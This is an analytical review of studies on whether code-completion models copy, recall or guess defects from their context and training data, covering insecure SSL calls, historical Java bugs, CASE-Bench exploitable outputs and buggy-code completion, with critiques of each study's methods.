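The researchers' example shows how hard it can be to locate a flaw. The file is a small client program that opens an encrypted connection to a server. Copilot filled the gap with code that specified a secure protocol version when nothing was inserted. But when the old `ssl.wrap_socket` call was inserted as a comment, Copilot wrote the same kind of call without specifying a version, and CodeQL reported the original vulnerability.

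That report comes from CodeQL's rule *Default version of SSL/TLS may be insecure*. By default, the function also permits TLS 1.0 and 1.1, two old versions of the encryption protocol with known weaknesses. Adding `ssl_version=PROTOCOL_TLSv1_2` fixes the call. The defect is a missing argument, so no particular piece of the comment contains it.

After the cut, the fragment still contains most of the call, so a model only has to add the certificate file and close the bracket to produce the vulnerability.

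This could count as pattern completion, but the model may not have detected a defect in the fragment. It could have copied the choice of function and completed the call in the usual way. A repaired call with the version as its last argument would have the same first half, so the only sign of a defect in the fragment is the function itself, which Python deprecated in version 3.7.

Leaving out the version was common long before these models existed. *python ssl socket echo test with self signed certificate* (2013), a blog post, contains a client "slightly modified from the Python 2.7.3 docs" that calls the function with a certificate file and the `CERT_REQUIRED` setting but no version. An even closer match is w3cschool's *11.10 在网络服务中加入SSL*, an online copy of a *Python Cookbook* recipe. Its client passes the same arguments to the function, uses the same certificate file name, `server_cert.pem`,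 and connects to the same port, 20000. The greeting it sends to the server differs only in punctuation.

Recall from training is therefore a serious possibility. The fragment could match a program that appeared many times in the training data, and the model could reproduce the rest. The file name `server_cert.pem` offers a partial test because it is in the deleted half of the comment. If a completion still contained it, recall would be a likely source, though the name is ordinary enough for a model to produce independently. The paper shows the shortened comment but not the tools' completions.

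Huang and colleagues took two precautions against recall, but neither does much to prevent it. They used only samples updated after December 2022, but an update to a file doesn't mean that the defective line is new, and both models came out in 2024, so their training data could include code from 2023. They also pointed out that the inserted comment makes each prompt different from the original file, but the rest of the file, which the models may have seen in training, stays the same.

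The no-comment control accounts for recall triggered by the rest of the file, but not for recall triggered by the fragment. Repeating the experiment with newly written, private code would help rule out recall from the fragment.

### Comparisons the experiment lacks

Huang and colleagues did not compare the text of the completions with the text of the comments, which is the simplest and most useful of the missing comparisons. Some of the defective completions may be exact copies, some may have new variable names, and others may share only the flaw. Without a count of each kind, even the results for whole comments can't show how often the tools copied. The researchers' code and data are online, so others may be able to make this comparison if the data include the completions.

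The experiment also lacks a control for the shortened comments. The harmless comments matched the length of the whole defective ones, and the experiment compared the half comments only with files that had no comment. This matters most in Cursor, where harmless comments often changed the number of defects. A fair comparison would use a harmless comment that also breaks off halfway, since unfinished code might itself affect what the model writes.

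The comments' subject matter is a bigger problem. A defective comment, even half of one, reveals what the original developer wrote in the gap, while a randomly chosen harmless comment does not. That could make the model more likely to write something similar to the original code, which had the defect. In the `ssl.wrap_socket` example, any comment that mentions the function might raise the count of defective completions, even one that calls it safely.

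A better control would be the repaired version of each comment, tested both whole and cut at the same place. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) describes a similar control for comments that explain how to solve a problem. The researchers had a language model introduce one error into each correct block of comments while keeping its length, number of lines and tone the same. Comments improved the generated code only when their content was correct. The same approach could show whether the flaw in a disabled snippet matters or only its topic does.

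### The case for pattern completion

The results for Cursor are the best evidence that the tools did more than copy. With half of the defective comment deleted, Cursor's counts were 45 to 180 higher than with no comment, and they stayed high at positions both near the completion point and far from it. Copying alone would explain this only if most of the deciding parts happened to be in the first half.

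The 128% figure for GPT-4o overstates how much of the effect survives. Most of the excess over 100% comes from the two positions directly next to the completion point, where the whole comment had an unusually small effect. One line above the completion point, the whole comment led to 475 defects and half the comment led to 604. Without these two positions, the surviving share is 108%, so deleting half the text still did not reduce the effect.

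Huang and colleagues suggest that Cursor checks for defects and that the shortened comments escaped this check. That would explain why half a comment could do more harm than a whole one, but they present no direct evidence of such a check. A model might also be less likely to repeat a complete snippet right next to where it is writing. Comparing completions when the snippet is adjacent and when it is farther away might show which explanation is better.

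The control with harmless comments also supports the researchers, since it shows that the extra defects don't come just from adding disabled code, at least when the comment is whole. The effect also persisted when tags marked the comment as vulnerable and, to a lesser extent, when the prompt told the tool not to refer to it. But a model that copies could also copy the defect despite tags and instructions, so this persistence is evidence that the effect is robust, but not that the tools infer the defect.

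It seems safe to conclude that a defective comment makes both tools more likely to write the defect. Half a comment also seems to be enough in Cursor, and in Copilot when it comes after the completion point. For Cursor, something besides copying the deciding part probably contributed, possibly pattern completion, recall from training, or a hint about which function to use followed by an ordinary mistake.

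### Other tests

The truncation test appears to have no published replication. The closest independent experiment is by Wu and colleagues, who found little difference between showing models a vulnerable function and showing them its patched version. This result held across several versions of the prompt, from loose imitation of the function's style to exact replication of its pattern, but their statistics did not account for the pairing of each vulnerable function with its patched version. They put the baseline vulnerability rate at 45% and think the models reproduce vulnerabilities mainly because of what they learned in training.

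This result and the one from the experiment with comments could both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. Huang and colleagues compared defective code with no code or unrelated code, while Wu and colleagues compared it with a repaired version of the same function. If a snippet mainly influences which functions and structure a model uses, it will have a large effect compared with no code and a small one compared with its repaired version. Wu and colleagues also used a different setup, sending C and C++ functions of at most 2,000 characters directly to the models, without an editor. Inserting repaired comments into the same 1,000 Python files would test more directly whether the choice of comparison explains the different results.

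## How much faulty output is word for word, and where the words come from

The experiment by Huang and colleagues did not show how often Copilot and Cursor copied the comments word for word. Other researchers have compared faulty output with a possible source. In some of their experiments, the faulty code was in the prompt. In others, it existed only in a project's history, so a model whose output matched it exactly could have copied it from the training data or made the same mistake independently.

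### Copying a wrong function from the prompt

Jones and Steinhardt put a wrong function above each of HumanEval's short Python problems. The function began with up to eight lines of the correct solution and ended with two lines that either joined the inputs into a string and returned it as `tmp` or printed each input in a loop. The same correct lines also followed the real task, so a model had to add only two lines to reproduce the wrong function in full.

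In the string version, putting a wrong function above the problem lowered Codex's accuracy from 47% to 33% when it had one correct line to start from, and from 70% to 40% when it had eight. Yet Codex reproduced the whole function in only 7% to 12% of its solutions, and CodeGen, an open model from Salesforce, did so in 4% to 12%.

The results differed for the printing version, which Codex reproduced in full in as many as 39% of its solutions and CodeGen in as many as 55%. These percentages all count correct solutions in the total, so they don't show how many of the errors were copies. The next table gives shares of the wrong solutions only, calculated from the published results for prompts with at least one correct line.

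| Wrong function | Model | Wrong solutions that copy the whole function | Wrong solutions that contain its last line |
|---|---|---|---|
| String version | Codex | 11–19% | 41–73% |
| String version | CodeGen | 11–17% | 47–88% |
| Printing version | Codex | 26–56% | 38–63% |
| Printing version | CodeGen | 44–74% | 62–85% |

Copying appears to explain little of the harm from the string version when only whole functions are counted, but about half or more when single lines are. The single-line figure probably overstates copied defects, because `return tmp` can end a function harmlessly and Codex sometimes worked the printing loop into a correct solution. Jones and Steinhardt also don't report how often the models write these lines with no wrong function above them.

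They do report such a baseline for a simpler test, in which the function above the task was unrelated to it and had a one-line placeholder body such as `pass` or `assert False`. Codex repeated that line in 81% of its outputs on average, compared with 4.5% when the function was absent. Its accuracy fell from 33% to between 2% and 11%, depending on the line. Copying explains most of the errors in this test. These models date from 2021 and 2022, but the newer open models that Zhang and colleagues tested repeated placeholders just as readily.

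Giving the wrong function and the task the same name didn't cause the copying, and may have discouraged it slightly. Jones and Steinhardt repeated the test with different names and describe the change as negligible, but Codex copied the printing version more often at every setting, in 20% to 48% of solutions instead of 7% to 39%.

### Matching a bug that the prompt does not contain

Guo and colleagues never showed the models the buggy line. They took 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs and their repairs, and gave seven models the code above each one. They kept only the first line that each model wrote. For a generated line $s$ and a reference line $t$ (the historical bug or its repair), their similarity score is

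$$\mathrm{score}(s,t) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\mathrm{lcs}(s,t)}{\max(|s|,|t|)} + 1 - \frac{\mathrm{lev}(s,t)}{\max(|s|,|t|)}\right].$$

Here $\mathrm{lcs}$ is the number of characters the two lines share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and $\mathrm{lev}$ is the edit distance. A score of 1 means the lines are identical. A line that scores below 0.4 against both references counts as unlike either. Otherwise, it counts as close to the reference it resembles more.

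The score can depend on a single character. In the `GeneralPath` example, the buggy line and its repair are each 50 characters long and differ only in whether they use `p1` or `p2`, so they score 0.98 against each other. Guo and colleagues did not run the completed code, but they had ten volunteers, all students or developers, classify a sample of completions by hand. The volunteers agreed with the automatic categories in 251 of 300 cases.

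| Model | Identical to the bug | Close to the bug | Identical share of the two | Identical to the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 152 | 32 | 83% | 151 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91 | 87 | 51% | 125 |
| GPT-4 | 59 | 95 | 38% | 67 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 42 | 105 | 29% | 57 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 27 | 88 | 23% | 31 |
| CodeGen-350M | 26 | 119 | 18% | 30 |
| Gemma-7B | 18 | 102 | 15% | 34 |

Guo and colleagues report that an average of 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, and that the share for GPT-4o was 82.61%. The GPT-4o figure is right (152 of 184), but the average doesn't follow from their counts. Pooling all seven models gives 415 of 1,043, or 39.8%, and averaging the seven percentages gives 36.7%. Without GPT-4o, the pooled share falls to 31%.

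The paper also states that nearly 28% of the bugs GPT-4o produces are identical to buggy code in its training set. But the exact figure, 27.84%, is 152 out of all 546 completions, including the correct ones. The researchers also did not search the training set, which OpenAI has not published.

The larger problem is that a generated line counts as a bug only if it resembles the historical bug, which makes exact matches look more common among errors than they are. GPT-4o wrote another 185 lines that resembled neither the bug nor the repair. If those were all wrong, exact matches would make up 41% of its errors, not 83%. For the seven models together, the share would fall from 40% to 15%. But some of these lines are probably fine, because 28% to 52% of the lines the models wrote when completing ordinary code were also of this kind. The true share for the seven models is therefore likely between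 15% and 40%.

### Memory or a likely guess

Guo and colleagues think GPT-4o had memorized the bugs it matched exactly, and a comparison with ordinary lines, mostly from the same files as the bugs, supports this. GPT-4o reproduced the original text of 34% of the ordinary lines, but at the buggy places it wrote exactly the bug or exactly the repair 55% of the time. The other six models had fewer exact matches at the buggy places than on ordinary lines. A model that had memorized only the projects should do about equally well on both, so GPT-4o may have seen Defects4J itself, which lists each bug next to its repair.

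In the other comparison, Guo and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o and Gemma-7B on ConDefects, a collection of newer bugs from October 2021 to September 2023, and concluded that the patterns were similar. The ratio of correct to buggy completions was similar, but the share of GPT-4o's buggy completions that matched the original bug exactly fell from 83% on Defects4J to 21% (117 of 567). Gemma's share barely changed, from 15% to 19%, so the newer bugs weren't generally harder to match. Most of GPT-4o's exact matches on Defects4J therefore probably came from memory, and both models can probably match about a fifth exactly with little help from it.

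The other models' results look more like guesses. Most matched the bug and the repair about equally often, as one would expect if the code above the line fit both. The matches became rarer when Guo and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. They took this to mean that the models were recalling less training data, but a higher temperature would also make likely guesses rarer.

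In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test of the same kind. Their 16,899 Java bugs each sit in one statement and fit one of 16 templates, such as a wrong variable name or a call to the wrong method. They removed any bug whose repair came with other changes, so that the code above the bug would not favour either version. Then they gave each model the code above the bug and checked whether its output contained the bug or the repair, ignoring whitespace.

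The largest Codex model wrote 4,452 of the known bugs, 2,267 of the repairs, and neither in the remaining 10,180 cases. All nine models tested produced more known bugs than repairs, with ratios from 1.3 to 2.1. Jesse and colleagues checked 401 of the unmatched Codex outputs by hand and judged 90% to be wrong. If that rate holds for the rest, the known bugs make up about 32% of this model's faulty output.

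The dates are evidence against a simple memory explanation. Developers had repaired all of these bugs by February 2019, and OpenAI collected the Codex training data in 2020 or later, so a model that recalled the current version of each file would write the repair. But old copies of a file can survive in other repositories, and a bug that lasted longer has more chances to spread. The bugs that Codex reproduced had lasted a median of 265 commits (saved changes to the project) before the repair, compared with 106 for those where it wrote the repair. However, a bug might also last because it looks normal, which would make it hard for a reviewer to notice and easy for a model to guess. Codex gave the bugs and the repairs about the same probability.

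An experiment with comments gives better evidence for guessing. Jesse and colleagues had another model describe the repaired code in plain language, then added that description to the prompt as a comment. The number of repairs Codex wrote rose from 2,267 to 5,149, and the number of bugs rose from 4,452 to 5,329. The comments were new text, so they are unlikely to have been part of any memorized file. A rough description of a line's purpose was enough for Codex to produce the line's exact wording in thousands more cases, including hundreds more bugs. The description could still have cued memorized code, but there are often few ways to write a short Java statement.

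A model can also make a familiar mistake without copying it from a particular file. Jones and Steinhardt asked Codex for small functions that combine two operations, such as squaring and adding. Accuracy was 50% when the request called for the usual order (square, then add) and 17% when it called for the reverse (add, then square). In 75% of the wrong answers to the reversed requests, Codex wrote the usual order. They suspect that the usual order is more common on GitHub, but they did not count.

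These tests did not examine the training data. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) did so for the same collection of simple bugs in *Model See, Model Do?*. They searched the Stack v2, a public collection of code that forms all or part of the training data of StarCoder2, Mellum and SmolLM3. For 67% of the pairs, they found neither the bug nor the repair. Where they found only one, it was more often the repair. The models still wrote the buggy line far more often than the repair. Having the bug in the training data made this much more likely, while having the repair there helped only slightly.

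Memorization therefore contributes to the exact matches but can hardly explain all of them. The search looks for matching chunks of 50 characters, so it would miss a copy with different variable names. It may also count a bug as present in the training data when it is not, because Al-Kaswan and colleagues had to pad short lines with the surrounding code. A matching chunk may contain mostly that code and not the token that distinguishes the bug from its repair. When the researchers scored each version by its least likely token, the models gave the repair the better score, whether or not the bug was in their training data. A model can apparently rate a repair above a bug by one measure and still write the bug.

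In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested for memorization without access to training data. They made small changes to a model's input that a human reader would ignore, then increased them step by step. They assume that performance drops suddenly if the model has memorized the answer and declines gradually if it has not. Their sensitivity score is the largest drop in performance between consecutive steps. Across eight open code models, scores were 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other collections of program repairs.

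This fits the low identical shares of the open models in the study by Guo and colleagues. Djiré and colleagues did not include GPT-4o in the comparison, so the result does not cover that model. They also point out that high sensitivity can have another cause, since a model with a poor grasp of a problem may fail when the problem is reworded.

Real vulnerabilities show a similar split between old mistakes and their repairs. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, gave Copilot the code that preceded about 150 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. Copilot wrote the original vulnerability in about 33% of cases and the original repair in about 25%. It was more likely to write the vulnerable version if the vulnerability was older. Older flaws have had more time to spread into training data, but so have their repairs.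 The surrounding code may also be written in an older style and lead a model to use older coding practices.

### Imitation in code that works but is exploitable

Exact matching would miss a model that borrows the structure of insecure code and rewrites the details. Yu and colleagues looked for this with CASE-Bench, a benchmark of 145 tasks from 51 open-source projects. For each task, they removed code that the developers had later repaired and asked a model to write a replacement from a description of what the code should do, with no mention of attacks or defences. They then built the project, ran functional tests and attacked it with an exploit. They were mainly interested in cases where the code passed every test but the exploit still worked.

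In 74 of the tasks, the project also contains an insecure exemplar, meaning other code that handles the same untrusted input without the necessary check. Yu and colleagues inserted one exemplar at a random place in a context that included the project's safeguards, such as its permission checks. This raised the share of working but exploitable code by the 6.3 points mentioned earlier, even though the safeguards were still there. Irrelevant code of the same length in the same place raised the share by only 0.6 points, and even 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code added at most 0.9 points, so the exemplar's content clearly mattered.

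This is good evidence that insecure code in the context causes more insecure output, but it doesn't show how much of that output is copied. To measure this, Yu and colleagues labelled the 21,945 outputs from their main comparison that worked but were exploitable. The comparison covered six models and 19 ways of choosing the context. An output could have several labels.

| Label | Meaning | Share of exploitable outputs |
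|---|---|---|
| Missing | The context lacked a project safeguard that the task needed | 44% |
| Imitated | The output resembles an insecure exemplar in the context | 19% |
| Unused | A safeguard was in the context, but the model did not use it | 16% |
| Knowledge | The model omitted a standard defence that needs no project code | 13% |
| Misused | The model called a safeguard, but the exploit still worked | 10% |
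| Other | For example, a defence against the wrong attack | 6% |

For the "imitated" label, an output's syntax tree had to be at least 0.7 similar to an exemplar's. This label was the least reliable, with a precision of 0.72, so more than a quarter of the outputs that received it were probably mislabeled. Correcting for that alone would reduce the 19% to about 14%, but the label may also miss imitations that fall below the similarity threshold.

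The 19% is also calculated over tasks where imitation was impossible, since only about half the tasks have an exemplar anywhere in the project. If the exploitable outputs were spread evenly across tasks, about 37% of those on tasks with an exemplar would be imitated. This is a rough estimate because Yu and colleagues don't report the label counts for those tasks separately.

Similarity to an exemplar doesn't prove that the exemplar caused the flaw. Yu and colleagues describe a case in OpenEMR, a medical records program, in which any logged-in user could amend a patient's record. Similar pages in the project also lack the permission check, and they attribute most of the insecure outputs to imitation of those pages. But when the models saw only the file they were editing, they produced no secure version in 18 attempts. At least some of the outputs that resemble the unchecked pages would therefore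 probably have been insecure even if the models had not seen those pages. A useful control would measure how often outputs resemble an exemplar that the model did not see.

The insertion experiment gives a causal estimate instead. With the safeguards in the context and no inserted exemplar, 37.5% of outputs across all tasks were working but exploitable. If the rate was similar on the 74 tasks with an exemplar, the 6.3 points added by the insertion would be about 14% of the exploitable outputs after it. The increase could include pattern completion as well as copying, because the exploit detects the flaw but not the source of its wording.

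Missing safeguards mattered about as much as bad examples. Removing one kind of safeguard from the context reduced the share of secure outputs by 3.9 to 8.1 percentage points. Copying can also help the developer. In the image library libjpeg-turbo, the code that reads GIF files crashed on images with zero width, while the readers for other formats checked for zero width. When GPT-5.4 had one of those checks in its context, it reproduced the check and wrote secure code in every run.

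Recall from training doesn't seem to drive these results. Yu and colleagues rewrote 40 tasks so that the code looked different but did the same thing, and the share of secure outputs changed by at most 1.6 points. Excluding outputs nearly identical to the original vulnerable or repaired code did not change the ranking of the methods for choosing context. Some recall is still possible, since most of the vulnerabilities became public before 2024.

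The total also depends on the choice of security check. Among 28,984 outputs that passed the functional tests, static analysis flagged 15,068, while the exploits succeeded on 21,945. The two checks disagreed on 36.8% of the outputs. Static analysis missed 40% of the outputs that the exploits broke, including some with off-by-one errors in their bounds checks, and flagged 27% of those that withstood the exploits, some of which may have had other flaws. The share of faulty code that counts as imitation could therefore differ between the two checks, even with the same outputs and similarity threshold.

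Yu and colleagues also ran coding agents on the same tasks, with 1,305 runs across Claude Code and two versions of SWE-agent, an open agent. The agents wrote working code more often than the best method without an agent, but the share of secure code hardly changed. They came across the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. On tasks that had an insecure exemplar, they came across it in 43% to 51% of runs. Their search queries help explain this, because 71% were about functionality and only 9% used security terms.

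Agents that had seen an exemplar wrote working but exploitable code in 61.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for those that had not. The 13-point gap is about twice the effect of inserting an exemplar, but it doesn't isolate imitation, because the agents chose what to read and may have found more exemplars on tasks that were already harder to secure. Agents did not use the safeguard in 41% of the runs in which they saw it.

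### How much copying can explain

The figures for copying and matching range from about a tenth of faulty output to nearly three quarters, even without CodeGen:

| Evidence | Location of the faulty source | What counts as a match | Share of faulty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Steinhardt, Codex, string version | Prompt | Whole function | 11–19% |
| Same outputs | Prompt | Last line | 41–73% |
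| Guo and colleagues, seven models | Project history | Identical line | 15–40% |
| Jesse and colleagues, largest Codex model | Project history | Identical statement | About 32% |
| Yu and colleagues, labels | Context from the project | Similar syntax tree | 19% |
| Yu and colleagues, inserted exemplar | Context from the project | Additional exploitable outputs | About 14% |

An average of these numbers would have no clear meaning. For the historical bugs, the prompt did not contain the buggy line, so the results are not evidence of copying from the prompt. At most, a model could have copied the part that makes the line buggy from a similar line nearby, as GPT-3.5 may have done with `p1`. The other rows concern code that the model could read, but they count different kinds of errors. A wrong answer to a short Python exercise doesn't solve the problem, while the exploitable outputs in CASE-Bench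 solve the problem but have a security hole.

The studies also differ in how much text has to match. Reproducing one line is easier than reproducing a function, and a syntax tree can match when hardly any of the words do. None of these measures checks specifically for the deciding part. When models copy from the prompt, whole copies probably explain a minority of errors if the shown code is a plausible attempt at the task, and most errors if it is a one-line placeholder. For the printing version, the share falls in between and varies widely by model.

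To compare the results directly, researchers would have to mark the part of each snippet that makes it defective and record whether that part was in the prompt, the training data, both or neither. Al-Kaswan and colleagues nearly do this for training data, but their search can't always distinguish a bug from its fix. Adding the same bugs to prompts for StarCoder2, whose training data is public, would let researchers measure both copying from the prompt and recall from training data in one model.

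## Completing live code that already contains part of a bug

In most of the experiments so far, the faulty code was in a comment or a separate function, and the model could have ignored it. The model has fewer options when the flaw is in the unfinished code itself. A suggestion at the cursor has to continue what the developer typed, so the model can either proceed as if the code were correct or compensate for the flaw in the code it adds. Removing the flaw requires a tool that can edit earlier lines.

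### Potential bugs

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced this task as "buggy-code completion" in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*. Whether a partial program is correct depends on how it is completed, so they define a potential bug relative to a particular completion. Let $p$ be the beginning of a program and $c$ a completion for which $p \,\|\, c$ meets the specification. A small edit that turns $p$ into $p'$ is a potential bug if $p' \,\|\, c$ no longer meets it.

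Their example is a function that should return `True` if a bank balance ever falls below zero. Slightly shortened, the unfinished code looks like this:

```python
def below_zero(operations):
    balance = 0
    for op in operations:
        balance -= op    # the correct operator is +=
```

The usual next lines are `if balance < 0:` and `return True`. After the changed operator, these lines make the function report an overdraft as soon as someone deposits money. Because the variable now holds the balance with its sign reversed, a model could still complete the function correctly with `if balance > 0:`.

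The definition is broad enough to include renaming a variable in $p$, which would make the old completion fail but isn't a bug. Dinh and colleagues avoided such cases when they built their test sets.

### The 2023 experiment

For the main set, the researchers took reference solutions to HumanEval problems and replaced one operator with its opposite, such as `+` with `-` or `==` with `!=`. If the altered program failed a test, they made separate buggy beginnings by cutting it off after the altered line and after each later line except the last. This gave 1,896 buggy beginnings from 107 problems, each paired with a correct version. A few problems produced more than 100 beginnings and others only one, so the researchers averaged scores within each problem before averaging across problems.

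The other set has more natural bugs. It consists of 292 pairs of programs from coding contests, each pair written by the same person for the same problem. The judges rejected one program and accepted the other, and the first halves of the two differ by only a few characters. The model received the problem statement and the first half of one of the two programs.

Dinh and colleagues tested three sizes of CodeGen and two of InCoder, another open family, and sampled 100 completions of each partial program. They also tried three repairs. The simplest deletes the partial code and has the model start again. Another finds the most suspicious line, has InCoder rewrite it, and then completes the program. The last completes the program first, then passes it to RealiT, a model trained to correct wrong operators, variables and constants. The table shows the percentage of completions from the 2- and 16-billion-parameter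 CodeGen models that passed all tests.

| Input or repair | HumanEval, 2B | HumanEval, 16B | Contests, 2B | Contests, 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct beginning | 54.9 | 68.9 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Buggy beginning | 3.1 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| Buggy beginning deleted | 9.3 | 20.2 | 8.6 | 17.6 |
| Suspicious line rewritten first | 24.9 | 24.3 | 7.2 | 9.7 |
| Finished program repaired | 23.6 | 24.1 | 4.7 | 7.7 |

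A single wrong operator in the partial code eliminated nearly all of CodeGen-2B's successes, and the model did worse than with no partial code. The other models showed the same pattern. Depending on the model, the best repair recovered 31% to 55% of the loss on the HumanEval set but at most 23% on the contest set, where a bug may involve more than one token.

The repairs also damage good code, and a completion tool has no advance information about whether the code contains a bug. With correct HumanEval beginnings, rewriting the suspicious line lowered CodeGen-2B's score from 54.9% to 49.6%, and repairing the finished program lowered it to 27.7%. These figures imply that rewriting a line improves the overall score if at least one beginning in five has a bug. Repairing the finished program improves it only if more than half do, and deleting the code only if nearly nine in ten do.

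To find the suspicious line, Dinh and colleagues compared the probability a language model gave each token with that of the model's top choice. In their example, the wrong operator `==` had a probability of 0.01 and the right one, `!=`, had 0.95. This method identified the buggy line in about 82% of the HumanEval cases and 53% of the contest cases. A model's probabilities can therefore indicate a wrong operator even when its completion doesn't account for the error.

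### Correct code after a wrong line

The 3.1% score understates the quality of the code the model wrote. Dinh and colleagues kept an operator change only if it made the reference solution fail, so a model that writes the reference ending after a buggy beginning is certain to fail. They say that a good answer may alter the beginning, but plain completion can only add to it, so the model cannot change the operator.

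The contest set is also hard by design. The researchers removed 141 pairs in which the buggy half had no loops, conditions or output, because a model could ignore such a beginning. They kept 25 pairs in which the buggy half already prints a wrong answer for some input, which no continuation can undo.

To measure how much of the failure comes from the buggy beginning alone, Dinh and colleagues took the completions that CodeGen-2B had written after buggy HumanEval beginnings and attached them to the correct beginnings. The share that passed rose from 3.1% to 40.8%, compared with 54.9% for completions written after correct beginnings. By this measure, about 73% of the drop from 54.9% to 3.1% came from sound completions that failed because the bug remained in the beginning, and the rest came from worse completions. The figure was also 73% for the smallest CodeGen model. In 90% of the failed cases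 they examined, the model's most common completion was the same with and without the bug.

The model leaves the developer's incorrect operator in place and adds lines that would have been fine after the correct one, so it is neither copying a defect nor completing a defect pattern. A filter that compares the suggestion with the prompt would find no copied defect, and a reviewer who reads only the new lines would probably find nothing wrong.

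On the contest set, by contrast, restoring the correct beginning raised CodeGen-2B's score only from 4.3% to 4.6%. The model may have written worse code after these bugs, or its completions may not have fitted the accepted program, which can differ from the buggy one in more than the bug. Dinh and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two results, so the 73% figure should not be applied to natural bugs.

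### Working around the bug

CodeGen-2B did sometimes succeed. One HumanEval problem asks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The correct solution compares two numbers if their positions differ, and the altered one has `==` in place of `!=`. Here is a successful completion, with the variables renamed:

```python
for i, a in enumerate(numbers):
    for j, b in enumerate(numbers):
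        if i == j:          # the correct operator is !=
            continue        # the completion starts here
        if abs(a - b) < threshold:
            return True
return False
```

The model made the program correct by skipping the pair when the wrong condition holds. In another success on the same problem, it gave the faulty `if` statement no effect and did the comparison elsewhere. That completion was one of only two out of 100 that passed.

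The model probably produced the `continue` version easily because programmers often write loops that way, in which case it could have done so without detecting an error. The bank function has no similarly common workaround. Both `if balance > 0:` and a corrected operator would pass the tests and so get the same score, but correcting the operator would serve a developer better, because the first leaves a variable called `balance` that holds the opposite of the balance.

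CodeGen-2B did relatively well when the bug was on or near the last line of the partial code. A completion can still work around the bug at that point, but it has less room to do so after further lines written as if the code were correct.

### Whether Codex matched the quality of its context

For a 2021 test of Codex, Chen and colleagues wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of the first 30 HumanEval problems in alphabetical order. They put three of these solutions, or three correct ones, before each of 158 problems. The buggy code was complete and belonged to other problems, so a correct answer was always possible.

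One buggy solution is supposed to list the planets between two given planets, but it works only if the first is closer to the sun than the second. Another is supposed to sort the letters within each word of a sentence, but it sorts the whole sentence once for every word.

Some prompts also had a comment with an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs. This helped a little but did not close the gap in pass rates between prompts with buggy examples and prompts with correct ones. Codex did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so part of that gap comes from the benefit of correct examples. The paper shows the pass rates only as curves plotted against model size and does not list the numbers.

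Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex could write better code but was matching the code around it, as they expected of a model trained to predict the next token. They also expected the problem to get worse in larger models, because the gap had grown with model size.

A gap between results after clean and buggy code that grows with model size is weaker evidence than it sounds. It can widen in percentage points just because a better model starts from a higher score. *Inverse Scaling* points out that larger Codex models still wrote more correct code after buggy examples than smaller ones did. In the experiment by Dinh and colleagues, the loss on HumanEval grew from 42 points in the smallest CodeGen model to 52 in the middle one and 65 in the largest. Yet the share of successes that remained despite the bug rose slightly, from 1.6% to 5.6% and 6.4%.

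If unusual input merely confused Codex, the result would show a lack of robustness instead. Chen and colleagues called this probably the most important objection and replied that they had chosen common bugs, such as off-by-one errors and one-character mistakes, which often let a program run but give a wrong answer.

The reply is reasonable, but not every example fits it. One buggy solution in the appendix ends in `return x if is_prime(x)`, which isn't valid Python because the `else` is missing. Also, even if individual bugs are common, three wrong solutions under three clear problem descriptions may be rare. A fairer control would use correct solutions that are just as unusual, such as ones written in an odd style. If Codex did equally badly after those, confusion would be the better explanation.

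The false-label experiments by Halawi and colleagues support the idea that models match a specific error. The claim about Codex is broader, that poor code of any kind leads the model to write more poor code. In 2026, Sun and colleagues found only a small effect of that kind in coding agents when the nearby vulnerabilities were unrelated to the task.

### Models that may rewrite the code

Nobody seems to have run Dinh and colleagues' test on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which work through a problem in text before answering. In the closest newer experiments, the model gets a complete faulty program and can change any line.

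Small models often repeat a faulty program even when told it is wrong. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) had code models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters retry short Python problems that they had failed. When the prompt included the failed program and a notice that it was wrong, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when the model started afresh. Adding the test output to the prompt made no measurable difference to accuracy.

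Seeing the failed program lowered the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 6.1 percentage points in the smallest model and 6.9 in the middle one. The largest model lost about two points, which could have been due to chance. Verma found that all three sizes stayed about equally close to the old program, and that the better models lost less because their failed attempts were better. Showing less of the faulty program may also help. In *Executing as You Generate* (2026), models usually fixed more errors when they continued from the point of failure than when they were given the whole faulty program.

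Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, tested larger OpenAI models on real C++ contest submissions that had been rejected. The models were asked either to fix the program with as few changes as possible or to solve the same problem from scratch. The table gives the percentage of correct programs for all 356 submissions (averaged here from the published groups) and for the 115 that their submitters fixed with the smallest changes.

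| Model | Fix, all | From scratch, all | Fix, smallest changes | From scratch, smallest changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 76 | 90 | 73 | 90 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83 | 90 | 89 | 90 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 53 | 70 | 63 | 77 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning | 89 | 96 | 95 | 93 |

Faulty code still usually led to worse results than no code, as it did for CodeGen, but the drop was far smaller. Given a buggy beginning, CodeGen-2B lost two thirds of the successes it had with no code. Given a faulty program, GPT-5.1 lost about a quarter without reasoning and 7% with it. For the smallest bugs, which are most like a changed operator, GPT-5.1 with reasoning did no worse than with no code.

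Much of this improvement comes from the easier task, since the prompt told the models that the program had a bug and what verdict the judges had given, and the models could edit every line. Some of the remaining penalty may come from the instruction to change as little as possible, because a stricter version usually lowered scores further. The problems were also public, so the models may have remembered solutions, which would help most when they started from scratch. The comparison within GPT-5.1 is cleaner because only the reasoning differs, and reasoning clearly made the faulty program less harmful there.

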